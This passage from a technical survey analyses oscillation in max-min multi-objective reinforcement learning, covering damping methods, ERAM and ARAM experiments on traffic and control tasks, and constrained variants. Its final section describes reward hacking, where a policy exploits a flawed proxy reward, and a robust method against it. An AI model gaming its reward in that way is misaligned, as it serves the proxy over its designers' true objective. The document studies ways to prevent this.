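The first two rows are directly comparable, and so are the two for smooth concave functions. Byeon and colleagues also count simulator queries, but their $\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}$ measures distance to a different solution, so their row can't be ranked against the first two. Simulator queries aren't interchangeable with online episodes, because an episode contains many transitions and the agent can't choose where they start. The policy-gradient rates omit the dependence on $\gamma$, $K$ and the policy class, and they hold under assumptions that remove the exploration problem, which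 the online rows include. Tran and colleagues' exponent is for a constrained problem, where the sample count also depends on the margin by which some policy meets the constraints.

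## Why the adversary's weights oscillate, and what damps them

The learner and the adversary can cycle even when returns are exact, because each player's best move depends on the other's latest one. Better return estimates alone therefore don't make the adversary's weights settle.

### The cycle in the one-decision example

In the running example, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ give rewards of $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$. Suppose the adversary starts with a weight of 0.6 on reward 1 and uses the multiplicative update with $\lambda=0.5$, while the learner always best-responds.

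| Round | Weights | Learner's choice | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | $a_1$ | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.75) | $a_2$ | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.40) | $a_1$ | (3, 0) |

While the weight on reward 1 is above one half, the learner picks $a_1$. The adversary then shifts weight to reward 2, the learner switches to $a_2$, and the weights return to where they started. The learner never chooses $a_3$. Every policy it picks has a lowest return of 0, while the average return vector approaches $(1.5,1.5)$.

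A smaller step size narrows the swings in the weights but, as noted earlier, not those in the policy.

### Rotation

If the learner also moves gradually, the switching becomes a smooth cycle. Leave out $a_3$, which loses probability anyway, and let $x$ be the weight on reward 1 minus one half and $y$ the probability of $a_1$ minus one half. The learner's score is then

$$3\big[(\tfrac12+x)(\tfrac12+y)+(\tfrac12-x)(\tfrac12-y)\big]=1.5+6xy.$$

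Apart from the constants, this is the game $xy$, in which the adversary chooses $x$ to make the product small and the learner chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new point is $(x-\eta y,\ y+\eta x)$, and its squared distance from the solution is

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. The step is always at a right angle to the line from the current point to the solution, so it moves the players around the solution and slightly outwards. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles after 139 steps. A smaller step size only slows the growth. The distance grows by about 37% per revolution at $\eta=0.1$ and by 3% at $\eta=0.01$. If the players instead take turns, with the learner responding to the adversary's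 new $x$, the spiral becomes a closed loop and they still never reach the solution.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses this game to explain oscillations in constrained reinforcement learning, and notes that the averages of $x$ and $y$ converge even though the latest values spiral outwards. With a fixed step size, this holds only if $x$ and $y$ are bounded. The average of $x$ over $T$ steps is $(y_T-y_0)/(\eta T)$, which eventually grows without limit if $y$ is unbounded. In a max-min game the weights and probabilities are bounded, so the averages approach the solution, up to an error that shrinks with the step size.

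Multiplicative updates rotate in the same way. If both players in the running example use them with a step size of 0.1, a small oscillation around the even mixture takes about 42 rounds per cycle and grows by 60% each cycle, until the policy is close to $a_1$ or $a_2$ most of the time. More generally, mirror descent and its relatives can cycle or even behave chaotically in two-player zero-sum games (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*).

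### Lag, noise and scale

Rotation happens even with perfect information, but three other things can cause or worsen oscillations during training.

#### A learner that lags behind the weights

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the learner only partly optimizes its policy between multiplier updates. The multiplier can therefore drift away from its optimal value even if it starts there.

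The running example shows how much lag matters. Suppose the learner has an entropy bonus with $\tau=0.1$ and, as in ERAM, moves its log-probabilities a fraction $\varepsilon=0.04$ of the way to their target in each round. The adversary uses the plain multiplicative update. Linearizing both updates around the saddle point gives three ranges for the adversary's step size:

- Below about 0.00045, the weights settle without overshooting.
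- Between 0.00045 and 0.045, they overshoot, but the swings shrink.
- Above 0.045, the swings grow.

A learner that is ten times faster raises the first limit to 0.0045, because it follows the weights more closely. The second limit stays the same.

The value estimates can also lag if a single network predicts the value of the mixed reward, because its predictions become wrong whenever the weights change. For a policy with returns of $(10,0)$, the mixed value falls from 7 to 3 when the weights move from $(0.7,0.3)$ to $(0.3,0.7)$, and the network has to learn this from new data. In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) address this problem by learning a separate value function for each signal and combining them with the current multipliers. For a single constraint, they show that this can reduce the mean squared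 error of the value updates by up to the variance of the multiplier times the mean squared cost.

They tested this with two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the safe region. Over five training runs, the separate value functions led to safer policies throughout training. This method requires $K$ value functions instead of one, and they still go out of date when the policy changes. ERAM's deep version already has one output per reward, so it avoids the part of the lag that separate value functions remove.

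#### Noisy and biased returns

If the adversary targets only the lowest return, noise alone can make it jump between rewards when returns tie. Noise can also sustain a cycle that would otherwise die out, because each new error pushes the players away from the saddle point again.

With a constant bias, by contrast, the weights can settle at the wrong policy. If the adversary always overestimates one return by 0.5, for example, the weights can settle at a policy that neglects that reward, so stable weights don't prove that the policy is right.

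#### Rewards on different scales

Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the max-min policy unchanged but makes oscillations much more likely. The learner responds ten times as strongly to the weights, and the adversary responds ten times as strongly to the policy, so both limits on the adversary's step size in the calculation above fall by a factor of 100. A step size that works in one traffic simulation may therefore fail in another that measures waiting time in different units.

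Rescaling only some of the rewards changes the problem. If the second reward in the running example becomes ten times as large, the max-min policy plays $a_1$ 91% of the time instead of half. In a constrained problem, however, multiplying a cost and its limit by the same number leaves the set of allowed policies unchanged. Byeon and colleagues therefore say that the max-min criterion works best when all objectives have the same units.

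### ERAM on small random problems

Byeon and colleagues tested whether ERAM settles on randomly generated tabular problems. They used three sizes, with 50 problems of each:

| States | Actions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Rewards ranged from 1 to 20 and $\gamma$ was 0.95, so returns lay between 20 and 400. Both entropy coefficients were 0.05, and the step sizes were 0.01 for the policy and 0.0001 for the weights. At all three sizes, the average Nash gap in the original game, without the entropy bonuses, fell quickly within 5,000 steps. Since a Nash gap is never negative, large swings in opposite directions can't cancel out in its average, as they can in an average return.

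On three problems with two states, two actions and two rewards, ERAM's value approached the optimum to within a small gap caused by regularization, while the 2024 method of Park and colleagues kept oscillating over 3,000 steps.

The adversary's entropy bonus was far weaker than ERAM's theorem requires and probably contributed little to this stability. With these settings, it removes a fraction $\kappa\approx\lambda\tau_w=0.000005$ of any difference between the log-weights per step, or only 2.5% of the initial difference over 5,000 steps. The learner's corresponding per-step fraction is 0.01, 2,000 times larger. The damping more likely came from the learner's entropy bonus and the slow weight updates.

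The comparison doesn't isolate a cause either. The older method estimates its gradient from perturbed weights, uses a different weight update and trains its values differently, and any of these could cause the oscillation. Three problems are also too few to establish how often the older method oscillates, particularly since Byeon and colleagues picked them as representative examples.

The 50 problems per size are better evidence. If ERAM settled in all of them, a failure rate above about 6% would be unlikely for problems generated the same way. But some random problems have a deterministic max-min policy, in which case the game may hardly rotate. In the smallest problems, two probabilities describe the whole policy and one number describes the weights. The tests don't cover neural networks, exploration or long delays between an action and its consequences.

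### Restraining the adversary

#### KL-limited steps

The multiplicative update limits how far the weights can move in one round by penalizing the KL divergence from the previous weights. Without this penalty or an entropy bonus, the adversary puts all its weight on the lowest return. Byeon and colleagues equate this case with GGF-PPO, an earlier method that trains each batch on whichever reward is currently worst.

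Limiting the steps prevents sudden jumps but, as the 42-round cycle shows, doesn't stop the rotation. It can also let old returns influence the weights for too long. Suppose $\lambda=0.01$ and the learner needs 1,000 rounds to discover how to earn the second reward, with returns of $(3,0)$ until then. By then, the weight on the first reward is about $10^{-13}$. If the learner now switches to $(0,3)$, the weights take another 1,000 rounds to become even again, and the learner earns none of the first reward during that time.

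#### Entropy on the weights

An entropy bonus gradually reduces the influence of old returns on the adversary's weights. ERAM's update multiplies each past return's influence on the log-weights by $1-\kappa$ every round. With $\tau_w=1$, the weight on the first reward in the last example could never fall below 0.05.

A small $\kappa$ also averages out noise. Suppose two returns tie, $\tau_w=1$, and the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of 2. If we ignore the learner's reactions, the log of the weight ratio has a standard deviation of 2 for $\kappa=1$, 0.46 for $\kappa=0.1$ and 0.14 for $\kappa=0.01$.

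The drawback of an entropy bonus is that it biases the adversary towards equal weights. Suppose two actions have rewards $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The max-min policy plays the first action a quarter of the time, and both returns are 0.75. The learner will only mix the actions if the weights are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$, but the adversary now keeps the weights unequal only while the returns are unequal. The returns therefore have to differ by $\tau_w\ln3$, which reduces the lower one to $0.75-0.27\,\tau_w$.

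Montenegro and colleagues' quadratic penalty on constraint multipliers has a similar effect. With penalty coefficient $\omega$, the best multiplier is the constraint violation divided by $\omega$, so it stays positive only if the policy keeps violating the constraint slightly.

Reducing the regularization during training eventually removes the bias but slows convergence. For two-player zero-sum games, Cai and colleagues cite a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$ for a schedule that guarantees progress at every round. With a constant regularization coefficient chosen for a known number of rounds, the rate is about $1/T$, but the guarantee covers only the final round.

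#### Slower weight updates

Giving the adversary a smaller step size lets the learner catch up before the weights change again. This helps when the learner's best reply changes smoothly with the weights, as it does with an entropy bonus. The smaller step size doesn't remove the rotation. In the game $xy$ with step sizes $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta_x\eta_y}$ per step, so slowing one player only makes the spiral slower.

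Stooke and colleagues note that in constrained problems, if the multiplier moves slowly, the policy may violate the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect. In a max-min problem, slow updates delay the increase in the neglected reward's weight. With $\lambda=0.0001$ and returns that differ by 10, the adversary needs about 1,400 rounds to raise a weight from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Optimistic gradients

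Optimistic methods replace the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, which amounts to assuming that the gradient will change by the same amount in the next step as it did in the last. In the game $xy$, the extra term turns each step towards the equilibrium. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by 0.5% per step, whereas with ordinary gradients it grows at almost exactly the same rate.

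In a max-min game, the adversary's optimistic update is

$$w_{t+1,k}\ \propto\ w_{t,k}\,e^{-\lambda(2J_k(\pi_t)-J_k(\pi_{t-1}))},$$

and the learner's update uses $2Q_{w_t}^{\pi_t}-Q_{w_{t-1}}^{\pi_{t-1}}$ in place of the current values. It would be convenient to change only the adversary, because the learner could then remain a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. But Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player isn't enough in general. In the game $xy$, a single optimistic player cancels the outward drift almost exactly, and the two players keep circling.

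The ReLOAD paper proves convergence for games that are convex for one player and concave for the other, provided the step size is below a limit set by how fast the gradients can change. The theorem applies to a constrained MDP written in terms of state-action frequencies, but not to the parameters of a neural network. The paper reports that the algorithm also settles in experiments with function approximation.

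Optimism makes individual updates noisier. If the errors in successive gradients are independent, $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ has five times the variance of $g_t$, although most of the extra noise cancels in the next step. According to Cai and colleagues, optimistic multiplicative weights converge in zero-sum games with a single solution, but the last iterate can take arbitrarily long, so no rate holds for all games.

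### PID control of the multipliers

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller that has to keep a cost at its limit. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Such a controller reacts late because the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above its limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. In one of their robot simulations, the multiplier lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, the same lag as between $x$ and $y$ in the rotating game.

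PID control adds a term proportional to the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. They apply it to a single cost, but the same idea carries over to the logarithms of max-min weights:

$$w_{t+1,k}\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{s\le t}J_k(\pi_s)-\beta J_k(\pi_t)-\zeta\big(J_k(\pi_t)-J_k(\pi_{t-1})\big)\Big).$$

With $\beta=\zeta=0$ and equal starting weights, this is the multiplicative update. With $\beta=\lambda$ and $\zeta=0$, it is the optimistic update, because summing the terms $2J_k(\pi_s)-J_k(\pi_{s-1})$ counts the latest return twice. Changing only the adversary can therefore work, but the proportional term must be stronger than in the optimistic method. The table shows how the distance from the solution changes per step in the game $xy$ with $\eta=0.1$.

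| Updates | Factor per step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients, simultaneous | 1.005 |
| Ordinary gradients, taking turns | 1.000 |
| One optimistic player | 1.000 |
| Two optimistic players | 0.995 |
| Proportional term with $\beta=0.5$ for the adversary only | 0.979 |

Stooke and colleagues show that with the ordinary multiplier update, only the curvature of the objective and the constraint can damp the oscillation. A max-min payoff is linear in the state-action frequencies, so it has no curvature in those variables, and without entropy nothing damps the cycle with this update. The proportional term adds damping in exactly the directions that change the constrained return.

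The method has three step sizes to tune instead of one. Noise in the latest return directly affects the weights, and the derivative term amplifies it. Stooke and colleagues note that the derivative term acts predictively but can cause instability, and they leave a rigorous analysis of all three terms to future work.

The integral term can also grow too large. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes this happening when the constraints are tight and the initial policy is unsafe, because large violations add up quickly early in training. It replaces the sum $I$ of violations with a weighted average, updated by $I\leftarrow I+c(\delta-I)$, where $\delta$ is the latest violation and $c$ is a small weight. ERAM's update of the log-weights has the same form, with $\kappa$ in place of $c$. Both methods have the drawback that the average goes to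 zero once the violations stop, so the multiplier can stay positive only if some violation remains.

These controllers have not solved the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that primal-dual training can oscillate and that a slow multiplier allows violations. It lists PID control and more recent controllers among the remedies.

### Policies that take the weights as input

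Another approach uses the oscillation. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) add the multipliers to the state, so the policy becomes $\pi(a|s,w)$. They train it to act well for any multipliers it receives, and they keep updating the multipliers after training, while the policy is in use. They do this because, as described earlier, in some problems no fixed weighting of the rewards leads to the optimal policy.

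In the running example, the policy would play $a_1$ whenever the weight on reward 1 is above one half and $a_2$ otherwise. If the agent faces the choice repeatedly and updates its weights each time, it alternates between the two actions, and its average reward approaches $(1.5,1.5)$. The agent needs only one network and doesn't have to choose randomly between stored policies.

The policy has to perform well for all weights it might encounter, so it is harder to learn than a policy for one set of weights. The agent also has to measure all $K$ rewards while in use. A traffic controller with sensors on every road can do this, but the method doesn't work when rewards are only available in simulation. The rewards also take time to balance, so an episode with a single decision still leaves one reward at zero.

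*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a related idea, adding a variable to the state that tracks the constraint's running total. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues aims to rule out violations entirely by giving a reward of minus infinity once this total crosses the limit. The 2026 paper instead takes a penalty function of the total and subtracts its change from each step's reward. The amount subtracted at each step stays bounded, and these amounts add up to the difference between the final and initial penalties.

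### Turning the average into the last iterate

Cai and colleagues present a general way to convert average-iterate convergence into last-iterate convergence. Each player runs an ordinary algorithm in the background but plays the average of everything that algorithm has proposed so far. The background algorithm needs to know how its choices would have done against the opponent's latest proposal, while the player only observes payoffs against the opponent's average. If payoffs are linear, the player can work out the missing information. In round $t$, for example, an adversary that observes the return vector $\bar J_t$ of the average policy can recover the return vector of the latest proposal as

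$$t\,\bar J_t-(t-1)\,\bar J_{t-1}.$$

Applying this to optimistic multiplicative weights gives a last-iterate error of order $\log d/T$ in a zero-sum game where each player has at most $d$ actions. The error shrinks much faster than with ordinary optimistic methods, and the bound holds after every round. But the subtraction magnifies noise. With measurement errors of 0.1, the recovered return in round 1,000 is off by about 141. If players only observe the payoffs of the actions they take, the proven bound on the error is of order $(d/T)^{1/5}$, so guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about $10^{10}\,d$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

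This reduction helps max-min learning less than its rates suggest. A training program controls both players, so it can evaluate the background policies directly, without the subtraction. Cai and colleagues note that if only the final policy matters, a trivial solution is to run any no-regret algorithm and output the average at the end. For neural networks, though, outputting the average still means storing a mixture or training a new network to imitate it.

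### Does oscillation matter?

Oscillation does little harm if the agent can deploy a mixture, because the averaging theorem holds whether or not the individual policies settle. Damping methods add bias, noise or extra parameters to tune. Oscillation is also useful, since the policies at different points of the cycle do well on different rewards. A designer can save a few of them, measure their return vectors, and solve a small linear program for the mixture with the highest minimum return. In the running example, mixing two policies from a single cycle achieves the full value of 1.5.

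In practice, however, people usually deploy one network, so the result depends on when training stops. Moskovitz and colleagues show this with a simulated walker that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In a single training run, the walker alternated between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked stable because the runs were at different points in their cycles. If those points are random, averaging 25 runs shrinks the visible oscillation about fivefold but doesn't improve any individual policy.

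Choosing the best policy from the run instead of the last one sometimes helps. In the smooth version of the two-action cycle, the policy passes through the even mixture twice per revolution, and a designer who measures returns often enough can save it there. A learner that best-responds in every round never produces that mixture. With more than two rewards, even a smooth cycle may never bring all of the lowest returns close to the max-min value at once.

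## Experiments with neural policies on control tasks

Neural versions of these algorithms estimate returns from short batches of experience and update the adversary's weights after each batch, whether or not the policy has adapted to the current weights. The deep version of ERAM runs the current policy for 64 or 128 steps, makes two to eight passes of PPO updates on that batch, and then updates the adversary's weights once.

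With 128 steps per batch, a run of 100,000 steps contains only 781 weight updates. The error bound in ERAM's tabular theorem takes about 2,900 rounds to shrink tenfold, even at $\gamma=0.9$, so the theorem can't explain good results from such short runs.

ERAM without weight smoothing is GGF-PPO, a 2020 method that trains each batch on the currently worst reward. Both use PPO as the learner, so comparing them is the most direct test of whether smoothing helps.

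### Traffic lights

Byeon and colleagues trained traffic-light controllers for a simulated junction of four roads with four lanes each. Each reward is the negative total waiting time on one road or one lane. They used three scenarios:

- Base-4 has 10,000 vehicles and one reward per road. Of the vehicles going straight, 80% travel north or south.
- Asym-4 has 4,000 vehicles, also with one reward per road, but traffic from opposite directions is uneven.
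- Asym-16 has the same traffic as Asym-4 but one reward per lane. Training lasts 200,000 steps instead of 100,000.

Each method produced five policies, and each policy ran for 32 episodes. A policy's score is the lowest of its $K$ average returns, and the table gives the mean score over the five policies. DQN (deep Q-network) learns action values with a neural network. GGF-DQN uses DQN to maximize the expected minimum, and Avg-DQN uses it to maximize the average reward. The 2024 method is the algorithm that estimates its gradient from perturbed weights.

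| Method | Learner | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | PPO | −1160 | −2696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | PPO | −1387 | −2732 | −17,334 |
| 2024 method | Soft Q-learning | −1681 | −3510 | −23,663 |
| GGF-PPO | PPO | −1731 | −3501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN | DQN | −1838 | −3053 | −17,792 |
| Avg-DQN | DQN | −2774 | −4245 | −27,499 |

In all three scenarios, waiting on the worst road or lane is 20–22% lower with ERAM than with GGF-PPO. This is the best evidence in the table that smoothing helps, although tuning may explain part of the difference. Byeon and colleagues chose ERAM's two adversary settings separately for each scenario from 63 combinations, while GGF-PPO has no such settings.

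The table doesn't include confidence intervals. If the standard deviation between training runs were 15%, a 20% difference between two five-run averages would be about two standard errors. The repeated advantage over GGF-PPO is therefore fairly convincing, but ARAM's 1% lead over ERAM in Asym-4 is no evidence that ARAM is better.

Comparisons between rows with different learners are harder to interpret. GGF-DQN optimizes the wrong objective, yet it comes within 3% of ERAM in Asym-16. Because the only average-reward baseline uses DQN, its poor scores could come from the learner rather than from averaging the rewards.

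#### Different runs neglect different lanes

Byeon and colleagues also report scores under an older metric, which averages each reward's return over the five policies before taking the minimum. They prefer their own metric because the older one doesn't show how well each policy performs. The older metric is also useful because it equals the lowest return of a mixture that draws one of the five policies for each episode.

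In Asym-16, mixing improves the 2024 method from −23,663 to −17,754, but ARAM only from −15,043 to −14,399. The 2024 method's runs therefore seem to end with policies that neglect different lanes, which would happen if its weights oscillate and training stops at different points in the cycle. Some of the improvement comes from averaging away noise, which makes the measured minimum less pessimistic. In Asym-4, ERAM is slightly better than ARAM on the older metric, at −2568 against −2589.

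#### Cost

The table shows training times in minutes, with standard deviations over five runs on the same hardware.

| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERAM | 111 ± 2.6 | 87.2 ± 2.4 | 356 ± 27 |
| ARAM | 120 ± 3.9 | 87.4 ± 2.4 | 365 ± 20 |
| GGF-PPO | 122 ± 4.0 | 84.8 ± 2.2 | 394 ± 5.5 |
| 2024 method | 346 ± 14 | 241 ± 6.3 | 1125 ± 95 |

ERAM takes about a third as long as the 2024 method and about as long as GGF-PPO, so smoothing the weights adds almost no time. With four rewards, ERAM uses 13,704 parameters, while the 2024 method uses 274,084 because it keeps 20 copies of the network. Going from four to 16 rewards adds only 780 parameters to ERAM, because each extra reward needs one more output of the value network.

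#### Sensitivity to the adversary's settings

The ablation varies the step size $\lambda$ and the fraction $\kappa$ by which the adversary moves its log-weights towards their target in each update. ARAM is much less sensitive to these settings than ERAM, which is arguably a stronger argument for it than its lead in the main table. In Base-4, the worst scores are about −6,000 for ERAM and −1,700 for ARAM. In Asym-16, they are about −32,500 for ERAM and −20,000 for ARAM. A badly tuned ERAM does worse than Avg-DQN, while a badly tuned ARAM still beats the 2024 method in Asym-16.

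Byeon and colleagues find that ERAM becomes sensitive when $\kappa$ is close to 1, where the KL penalty has almost no effect. They treat these settings as a test of what the penalty contributes, but the settings also change the entropy bonus, because $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ determine its coefficient, $\tau_w=\kappa/(\lambda(1-\kappa))$. At $\kappa=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the coefficient is 99,000, so returns that differ by 1,000 lead to nearly equal weights. ERAM is then effectively maximizing the average reward, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

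The scale of the rewards also affects how smoothly ERAM changes the weights. With ERAM's settings in Base-4, a difference of 100 between two returns would multiply the ratio of their weights by about $e^{13}$ in one update. If the code used returns on the scale of the results table, the weights would jump almost as abruptly as in GGF-PPO, so ERAM can smooth them much only if training uses smaller returns.

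#### Three other environments

Byeon and colleagues also tested the methods on three smaller tasks, training for 100,000 steps on each. In the species task, the agent manages populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, with a separate reward for each species. In MO-Reacher, the agent controls a two-jointed robot arm and earns more reward for each of four targets the closer the arm's tip is to it. In Four-Room, the agent has up to 200 steps to collect two types of item, with a separate reward for each.

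| Method | Species | MO-Reacher | Four-Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | 31 | 25.27 | 1.80 |
| ERAM | 27 | 25.13 | 1.56 |
| 2024 method | 27 | 23.54 | 1.02 |
| GGF-PPO | 27 | 24.32 | 1.47 |
| GGF-DQN | 22 | 23.90 | 0.02 |
| Avg-DQN | 4 | 22.44 | 0.12 |

ERAM's advantage over GGF-PPO is much smaller here: 6% in Four-Room, 3% in MO-Reacher and none in the species task. GGF-DQN scores near zero in Four-Room, which fits the earlier explanation of how learning from the expected minimum can stall. But Avg-DQN fails there too, so the problem may be DQN itself.

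### Max-min policies with a constraint

In 2026, Park and colleagues tested their constrained max-min algorithm on three tasks. The neural version for continuous actions updates the value network three times and the policy once per weight step, instead of solving each mixed-reward problem before changing the weights. An extra output layer on the policy network predicts the returns used in the weight update.

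In the first task, the agent heats and cools a building with 23 zones. Each of the three rewards measures comfort in one part of the building (bottom, middle or top), and a constraint limits power use. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot earns a separate reward for its speed in each of two directions. Friction slows it in one direction, and a constraint limits its energy use. In the third, the agent controls traffic at a 16-lane junction with a cap on carbon dioxide emissions.

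Each cell gives the cost followed by the lowest return, averaged over five runs. The average-reward baselines use soft actor-critic (SAC), an entropy-regularized method for continuous actions, in the first two tasks and PPO in the third.

| Algorithm | Building (limit 180) | Robot (limit 50) | Traffic (limit 70,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 227.8 / 433.9 | 146.5 / 48.2 | 82,698 / −27,523 |
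| Average reward | 203.7 / 641.5 | 275.3 / 98.8 | 77,757 / −20,434 |
| Average reward with constraint | 171.4 / 620.9 | 47.8 / 83.0 | 67,887 / −27,830 |
| 2024 max-min method | 202.1 / 653.6 | 111.7 / 92.7 | 73,162 / −21,527 |
| ARAM | 276.9 / 664.3 | 620.7 / 101.3 | 88,748 / −19,700 |
| Constrained max-min | 178.7 / 639.8 | 28.3 / 92.2 | 69,147 / −25,229 |

Only the two constrained algorithms stay within the limits, as expected, since the others don't account for them. Of these two, the max-min algorithm has the higher minimum return in every task, by 3% in the building task, 11% in the robot task and 9% in the traffic task. In the traffic task, though, its minimum return is only 8% better than that of random actions. The average cost in the building task is also so close to the limit that individual runs may have exceeded it.

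The unconstrained rows suggest that a good learner matters more than the adversary in these tasks. ARAM has the highest minimum return in all three, but the average-reward baseline comes within 4% of it each time and beats the 2024 max-min method on the robot and traffic tasks. These results cast doubt on the large gap between ARAM and Avg-DQN in the earlier traffic study, where the baseline used a different learner. Four researchers worked on both studies, so the second doesn't independently replicate ARAM's good results.

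#### Removing one part at a time

The ablation on the building task separates the two sets of weights more cleanly.

| Version | Cost (limit 180) | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 178.7 | 639.8 |
| Fixed max-min weights | 178.1 | 626.7 |
| Fixed constraint multiplier | 200.7 | 653.5 |
| Both fixed | 222.0 | 646.9 |

Learning the max-min weights improves the worst part of the building by 2% at almost the same power use. The effect may be small because the weights can hardly change. Their step size starts at $10^{-6}$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of updates. Even with an update at each of the 800,000 training steps, the step sizes add up to only 0.0018, so a reward whose return stays 50 above the average of the three returns would lose at most 0.09 in weight.

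Changing the policy's entropy coefficient $\tau$ has a much larger effect. At $\tau=0.05$, the setting in the tables, the cost is 178.7 and the lowest return is 639.8. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.01 worsens both, raising the cost to 269.8 and lowering the lowest return to 563.6. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, where a small $\tau$ made the policy very sensitive to errors in the weights, but reduced exploration could also explain the result.

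These results are imprecise. When the robot's energy limit was tightened from 50 to 40, the algorithm's lowest return rose from 92.2 to 92.9 and its energy use rose from 28.3 to 36.5. A tighter limit can't raise the best achievable return, so either the policies for the looser limit were suboptimal or the difference is noise.

In the building task, the constrained algorithm takes 18.4 seconds per episode, or about 8.5 hours per run for the full training budget. Constrained average-reward training takes 13.5 seconds per episode (about 6 hours per run), and the 2024 max-min method takes 48.6 seconds (about 22.5 hours). ARAM takes 1.7 seconds per episode.

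### An adversary that chooses from correlated rewards

Sometimes a designer has one reward function and doesn't fully trust it. A policy can exploit mistakes in this proxy to score well on it while doing badly on the true objective, a problem called reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains policies against the worst reward function that is still plausible given the proxy.

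The set of plausible rewards depends on a reference policy whose behaviour the designer considers acceptable. Let $\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mathbb E_\pi$ be averages over the states and actions that the reference policy and $\pi$ visit, with discounted visits rescaled to sum to one. Shift and scale the proxy $r_p$ so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The adversary may choose any reward $R$ with

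$$\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R\,r_p]=\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Other fixed values for the mean and variance would not change which policy is best.

#### The worst reward in closed form

The paper finds the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation uses the fact that every allowed reward has the form $R=\rho\,r_p+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$. Here $z$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy $r_p$, so the adversary chooses only $z$.

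Let $\ell(s,a)$ be how many times as often $\pi$ visits a state-action pair as the reference policy does. Then $\mathbb E_\pi[z]=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[\ell z]$, so the adversary wants $z$ to be low where $\ell$ is high. Since $z$ can't correlate with the proxy, only the part of $\ell$ that a linear function of the proxy doesn't explain is useful to the adversary. The variance of this part is $\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[r_p]^2$, where $\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[(\ell-1)^2]$ measures how differently the two policies behave. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible score is

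$$\min_R\mathbb E_\pi[R]=\rho\,\mathbb E_\pi[r_p]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[r_p]^2}.$$

Suppose $\rho=0.6$ and the policy scores 2 on the proxy. If $\chi^2=5$, the worst case is $1.2-0.8=0.4$, which is better than the reference policy's score of 0. If the policy gets the same proxy score by behaving very differently from the reference policy, with $\chi^2=20$, the worst case is −2.

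The formula requires $\pi$ to stay within the states and actions that the reference policy visits, because rewards elsewhere can be arbitrarily bad. The algorithm, called Max-Min, estimates $\ell$ with a second neural network and uses PPO to maximize the worst-case score. Its adversary has no memory, unlike ERAM's, because it computes a new best response to every policy.

#### The linear variant

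The general adversary can choose implausible rewards, so Linear Max-Min restricts it to $R=\sum_i\theta_i\phi_i$, with known features $\phi_i$ and non-negative weights $\theta_i$. The same three conditions on mean, variance and correlation apply, but the weights need not sum to one. Once the features are transformed to be uncorrelated and of equal size, the worst-case weights have a closed form except for three multipliers, which the algorithm finds numerically.

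This simplification seems to change the problem slightly. The closed form keeps the weights on the transformed features non-negative, which generally isn't equivalent to keeping the original weights non-negative.

#### Traffic and pandemic results

The experiments used five trained policies per method and included a comparison with ORPO, an earlier method that maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. ORPO* is the same method with more training for the network that estimates $\ell$. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards speed while the true reward depends on commute time, and both rewards also include acceleration and headway (the distance between vehicles). In the pandemic task, the proxy omits political costs.

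Scores are relative to the reference policy, which always gets 0. The worst-case scores use $\rho=0.3$ for traffic and $\rho=0.7$ for the pandemic. They exclude trajectories that reach states and actions the reference policy never visits.

| Task and method | True reward | Worst case, any reward | Worst case, proxy features | Worst case, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: ORPO | 16.91 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
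| Traffic: ORPO* | 10.26 | −13,500 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Traffic: Max-Min | 12.70 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic: Linear Max-Min | 16.46 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
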